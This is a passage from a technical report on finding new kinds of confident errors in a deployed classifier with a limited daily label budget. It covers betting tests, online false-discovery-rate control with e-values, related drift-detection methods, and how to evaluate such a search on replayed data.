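Lakkaraju and colleagues look for the B queries with the highest total utility in a fixed pool, so every confident error they find adds to the score. On a stream, it matters more how many errors of a new kind the model makes before anyone notices. The aim is to minimise

harm = Σ_k (confident errors of kind k from its first appearance until its discovery),

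while buying at most B labels a day and keeping the expected share of false findings below a limit δ. A false finding is a reported group in which the model's error rate is acceptable.

The two objectives can favour different searches. Suppose one search uses 1,000 labels to find 300 more misclassified white dogs, a kind of error the engineers already know about. Another finds only 12 errors, but these include three kinds the engineers didn't know about. The first search is better for finding as many errors as possible, but only the second reduces the harm.

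The search can also take longer to find rare kinds of error. If the model makes 120 errors of one kind a day and that kind takes ten days to find, the harm is 1,200 errors. A kind that occurs twice a day does less harm, 200 errors, even if it takes 100 days to find. An operator could give serious errors more weight.

Nobody can calculate the total harm during the search, because it includes harm from kinds of error that nobody has found yet. Total harm can still guide the design of a search, and an evaluator can measure it in a simulation where the failures are known.

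### A daily procedure

The procedure below assumes a budget of 1,000 labels a day and counts it as a failure when more than 5% of a group's confident predictions are wrong.

```
every day:
    label 500 confident predictions chosen at random
    propose groups: clusters of unfamiliar inputs,
                    groups whose size has changed,
                    cases similar to errors from the audit
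    for each new group:
        freeze its description, set its threshold, money = 1
    divide 500 more labels among the open groups, up to a cap
    for each new label in an open group:
        money = money * (1 + stake * (error - 0.05))
        if money >= threshold: record and report the group
    close each test after 30 days; start again if needed

after every model update:
    run the new model on the stored labelled cases
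    start a new test for every recorded group
```

Bets win and lose money as in the betting test for a model's overall error rate, with "error" equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

Closing each test after 30 days lets old evidence expire, so a group's long good record cannot delay the alarm.

Each recorded finding should include a description of the group, some labelled examples and the model version. After an update, the stored examples serve as a regression test. But the new model may have trained on them, and the old audit covered only cases where the old model was confident, so the operator also needs some fresh labels for each recorded group.

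### An example with 1,000 labels a day

Suppose a model makes 100,000 confident predictions a day and is wrong on 1% of them. Then a new kind of input starts to make up 0.2% of these cases, or 200 a day, and the model gets 120 of them (60%) wrong. The random audit labels about one of the 200 each day, so it finds 0.6 of the new errors a day on average. The total number of errors the audit finds on average rises only from 5 to 5.6 a day, which is too small a change to notice.

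The audit finds its first new error after 1.7 days on average, by which time the model has made about 200 of them. Finding three, which might be enough to reveal a pattern, takes five days on average, during which the model makes 600 such errors.

Now suppose that the overnight grouping puts all 200 new cases in one group. The operator could use the other 500 labels to check all of them, but far fewer are enough. With the best stake for a 60% error rate, each error multiplies the money by 12 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.42. Five errors among eight labels bring the money to more than 18,000. If the threshold is 10,000, the operator can confirm the failure the next morning, after the model has made about 120 errors. An operator who doesn't know the error rate in advance would need a few more labels.

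This assumes labels arrive within hours. If they take 30 days, the model makes another 3,600 errors before the operator can confirm the failure.

If the grouping misses the new cases entirely, only the audit can find them, because none of the 500 targeted labels go to new cases. Spending all 1,000 labels on the audit would have found three errors in 2.5 days instead of five days, so targeting results in about 300 extra errors in this case. Checking the neighbours of audited errors can recover some of this loss. The audit finds between five and six errors a day, so labelling ten similar cases for each takes about 56 labels a day. If the cases most like a new error are also of the new kind, the first audited error can be enough to confirm the failure.

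The grouping may also only partly succeed. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* makes the general point: this 2023 paper notes that the power of subgroup monitoring depends on how far the chosen subgroups overlap with the one that is really getting worse. The table applies this to the example, using the best stake in each row and a threshold of 10,000:

| Share of the group that is of the new kind | Error rate in the group | Labels needed |
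|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 8 |
| 50% | 30.5% | 28 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 200 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 2,700 |
| 5% | 4.0% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the group as a whole is within the 5% limit, so the test should not report it even though it contains a serious failure.

A harmless group can also use up the labels. Suppose a new business partner sends 5,000 unfamiliar customers a day, and the model predicts correctly for 99% of them. If the operator labels the largest unfamiliar group first, all 500 targeted labels go to these customers every day, and the failing group gets none. Cao's covariate trigger similarly wasted labels on benign shifts. The hybrid rule did not prevent this, and requested about 99.98% of the labels after a switch from California to Alaska.

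Dividing the labels in proportion to group size would leave about 19 a day for the failing group, which is enough in this example. A daily cap of 25 labels per group would also work, and would let the operator test 20 groups a day. But the harmless group would then stay open for about eight days, because showing that a 1% error rate is below the 5% limit takes about 190 labels if the operator accepts a 1% chance of being wrong. Confirming a severe failure takes far fewer labels than clearing a safe group, so it makes sense to give every new group a few labels before giving any group many.

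### The closest existing system

There are tested methods for random audits, betting tests and discounting old evidence, but combining them is less common. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) tested PASS, a method that combines several of the steps.

PASS buys a fixed number of labels at each step and divides them between suspicious regions and neglected ones. For the first part, it picks an earlier labelled case with a probability proportional to its squared error, then buys a label for a point nearby. For the second part, it divides the input space into cells, draws a cell at random, and accepts it with probability

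p = min{(time since the last visit) / min(t, number of cells), 1},

where t is the current step. A cell that PASS has just sampled is never accepted, while one that it has neglected for long enough always is. Pyeon and colleagues prove that no cell is neglected forever. They recommend spending roughly 20% to 50% of the labels on neglected cells.

Pyeon and colleagues tested PASS on four mathematical functions, changing each in 1% of its input space and allowing 20 labels per step. Random sampling would put a label in such a region once every five steps on average. In an example with two inputs and a change at step 30, PASS was concentrating its labels around the changed region by step 38. The researchers report that PASS detected local changes better than the alternatives, with fewer labels. They also applied it to UK electricity prices.

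PASS predicts quantities, so its tests do not involve confident classification errors. It also chooses which inputs to label, whereas a lender can label only applications that people submit. Because the weights of old errors do not expire, PASS keeps requesting labels where those errors were large. The number of grid cells also grows quickly with the number of input variables. Four intervals for each of eight variables make 65,536 cells, and visiting each once at ten labels per step takes more than 6,500 steps. PASS raises one alarm for the whole stream and does not limit the share of false findings among groups.

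The grouping step has tested methods as well, but many of them assume a fixed dataset. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an oracle confirms whether individual cases belong to a suspected error group. The method needed as few as 2% of the labels on a toxicity-classification dataset. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates and checks hypotheses about where an image model fails, but notes that the evaluation data limit what it can find and that the hypotheses may be incomplete. Giobergia and de Alfaro monitor groups on a stream, but choose the groups during training. An operator could extract new groups from recent data every night, but each would add another chance of a false finding.

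### Limiting false findings when the groups keep changing

A search that tests 20 new groups a day runs 7,300 tests a year. If every group were safe and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator would get about 73 false alarms a year.

A continual search has to do both sequential testing, where evidence builds up about one fixed hypothesis, and online testing, where new hypotheses keep arriving and the tester has to decide on each. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on choosing subgroups from data, draws this distinction.

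The betting test can supply the evidence for online testing. Its money is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis of a safe group is true. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, build on a rule called e-LOND. It reports the t-th group if its e-value reaches 1/α_t, where

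α_t = δ × γ_t × (number of earlier findings + 1).

The γ values are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. Under this rule, the highest false share ever reached has an expected value of at most δ. The tests can depend on each other in any way, which is useful because groups can overlap and share labels.

With δ at 10%, γ_t = 6/(π²t²) and no earlier findings, the 25th group needs about 10,000 units of money and the 7,300th needs about 880 million. The higher threshold raises the number of labels needed from 8 to 18 for a group with a 60% error rate, and from about 450 to about 1,000 for a group with a 10% error rate. These increases are much smaller than the increase in the threshold because each label multiplies the money. Earlier findings lower the thresholds, so after nine findings each threshold is a tenth as high.

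In the standard setting, the tester decides on each hypothesis as it arrives, but the daily procedure runs many tests side by side. The proof still works if the operator sets each threshold when the test opens:

1. Suppose there are D findings when the t-th test opens. If this test later produces a false finding, there will be at least D + 1 findings in total, so it adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share.
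2. Its money M must have reached 1/α_t, so α_t × M is at least 1. The amount in step 1 is therefore at most α_t × M / (D + 1) = δ × γ_t × M.
3. For a safe group, M averages at most 1 when the test stops. The expected amount is therefore at most δ × γ_t, and these amounts add up to at most δ.

Step 3 fails if the operator tests a group with the same labels that suggested it. An algorithm could draw a boundary around three audited errors and obtain a group with a 100% error rate, even if the errors had nothing in common. The operator therefore freezes the group's description first and counts only labels that arrive afterwards. Cases from before that point can still be used if they are unlabelled and the operator chooses which ones to label without looking at their outcomes.

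Regrouping every night also causes a problem when a group's boundary moves, because the new version is a new hypothesis and its money should go back to 1. The operator could carry the money over, but reaching the threshold would then show only that at least one version of the group had exceeded the limit. Keeping the old description until its test closes avoids this, but the group being tested may be slightly out of date.

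*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes two further problems with long searches. In "alpha-death", a long run of safe groups leaves almost no error allowance for later tests. In "piggybacking", earlier true findings allow more false ones later. For example, a search with 90 true findings could add ten false ones in a single month and still have a false share of 10%. The paper proposes an error measure that gives older findings less weight.

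*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines e-values with this idea. Its basic rule uses a fraction of the remaining error allowance on each test, with a suggested initial fraction proportional to 1/T, where T is the total number of tests. A stream has no such total, but the paper also provides versions with decaying memory for long-running use. These versions replace the limit on false findings over the whole life of the search with one that gives more weight to recent findings.

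Other methods treat each group as a stream of its own. If there are K groups, the e-BH procedure sorts them by their e-values and reports the top k, for the largest k that satisfies

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/δ.

With 20 groups and δ at 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, but if there are four findings, each needs only 50. According to *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), the limit on false findings holds even if the tester uses past results to decide when to stop, provided the tests remain valid given everything the tester has seen.

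*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) extends e-BH to a set of sensors that changes over time. The choice of active sensors can depend on past data but not future data, and their number must have an upper limit K. For a deployed model, a group of inputs could take the place of a sensor. However, the method requires the distributions of the data before and after a change, so an operator would have to specify the model's error rates for both periods in advance.

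Because a change could happen at any time, Lee and colleagues average the evidence over every possible starting point. After 1,000 steps, the evidence from a recent change therefore has to be roughly 1,000 times as strong as at the start. This adds about six labels for a group with a 60% error rate and more than 330 for one with a 10% error rate. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in other methods that limit false findings, where late changes can take a long time to detect because the threshold has risen.

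The guarantee from Lee and colleagues also applies only to dates fixed in advance, while an operator usually acts when an alarm arrives. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows why this matters. If no group ever changes but the monitor raises a false alarm every 10,000 steps on average, anyone who waits for the first alarm will get a report in which every finding is false.

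They propose limiting the ratio of the error to the expected monitoring time. To allow 10% of detections to be false in a search expected to last 100 days, the operator sets the limit to 0.1/100 = 0.001 per day. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1,000 days. Their procedure covers a fixed list of groups, so it would have to be extended to handle groups that come and go.

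Several methods could therefore supply the missing error control, and e-LOND fits the daily procedure most directly. But the main applications in these papers are sensor networks, clinical trials and anomaly detection. Testing these methods on a model's errors would show whether their thresholds leave enough statistical power when the groups are imperfect and labels are scarce.

### Testing the search on replayed data

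An evaluator can test the whole search by replaying old data in the order in which they arrived. The data need a date and a true label for every case, and the replay would work as follows:

1. Train the model on the earliest data.
2. Plant failures in the later data at random dates, without telling the search how many there are.
3. Feed the cases to the search in order, and reveal a label only if the search buys it and the label delay has passed.
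4. Compare the search with a random audit that has the same budget.

An evaluator can plant a failure by keeping one kind of input out of training and letting it appear later, which uses real cases with real labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which uses evidence of drift to set the size of label audits, describes another method. The evaluator picks a subgroup of a chosen size and changes the inputs, the labels or both, only for its members. The evaluator should check that each change causes confident errors. The replay also needs some harmless new groups, to test whether the search uses up its labels on them.

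The main measures are the delay, the harm before discovery, the labels used per finding and the number of false findings. Delay alone can mislead. Suppose a 30-day replay contains five planted kinds of unknown unknown, each causing 120 confident errors a day. One search finds four of them one day after each appears but misses the fifth, which appears 20 days before the end. A random audit finds all five, each after five days. The first search's average delay is only one day because the average leaves out the kind it missed. But that search allows 2,880 errors, almost as many as the audit's 3,000. If both use 1,000 labels a day, the search uses 7,500 labels per finding and the audit uses 6,000.

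A reported group that nobody planted may still be a real blind spot. The evaluator has all the labels, so they can calculate the group's true error rate before counting the report as false. The evaluator also has to decide how closely a reported group must match a planted one, because a group that included the failure but covered half of the stream would hardly help an engineer find it.

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this test. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten change detectors on 16 streams. They count an alarm as correct if it comes within a set window after a change, and treat further alarms in the same window as repeats instead of false alarms. Their overall score is

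(share of changes detected) × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay).

A detector that catches 80% of the changes, with 20% false alarms and an average delay of a quarter of the window, scores 0.48. A continual search needs the same rule for repeat reports, because a second report of a known blind spot is neither a false alarm nor a new finding.

Iovine and colleagues also show that the ranking of detectors can depend on which model they monitor. On one stream, DDM ranked first of three detectors on a widely used older score when it monitored one model, and last when it monitored another. An evaluator should therefore repeat the replay with several models.

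Cerqueira and colleagues planted changes in seven real datasets, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. They first shuffled the cases to remove any changes already present, which also removed the natural time order. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors only on the other six. A test of continual discovery could also keep whole types of failure out of the tuning, since an operator can't tune a search on a failure that nobody has seen.

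The table compares these benchmarks with two earlier tests of local changes:

| Test | What changes | Labels available | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iovine and colleagues | The stream as a whole | All, immediately | Detection, false alarms and delay |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | Classes or input features | All, immediately | Detection, false alarms and delay |
| Giobergia and colleagues | A random subgroup of artificial loan applications | All, immediately | Whether the detector noticed a change |
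| Pyeon and colleagues | A small region of an artificial input space | 20 per step | Steps until the alarm |

None of the measures in the table counts the confident errors made before discovery. Giobergia and de Alfaro's experiments checked whether the right subgroups ranked near the top, but they had all the labels available. An evaluator could combine their ranking measure with a label budget and real time-stamped data. For lending, even this evaluation would cover only approved applicants.
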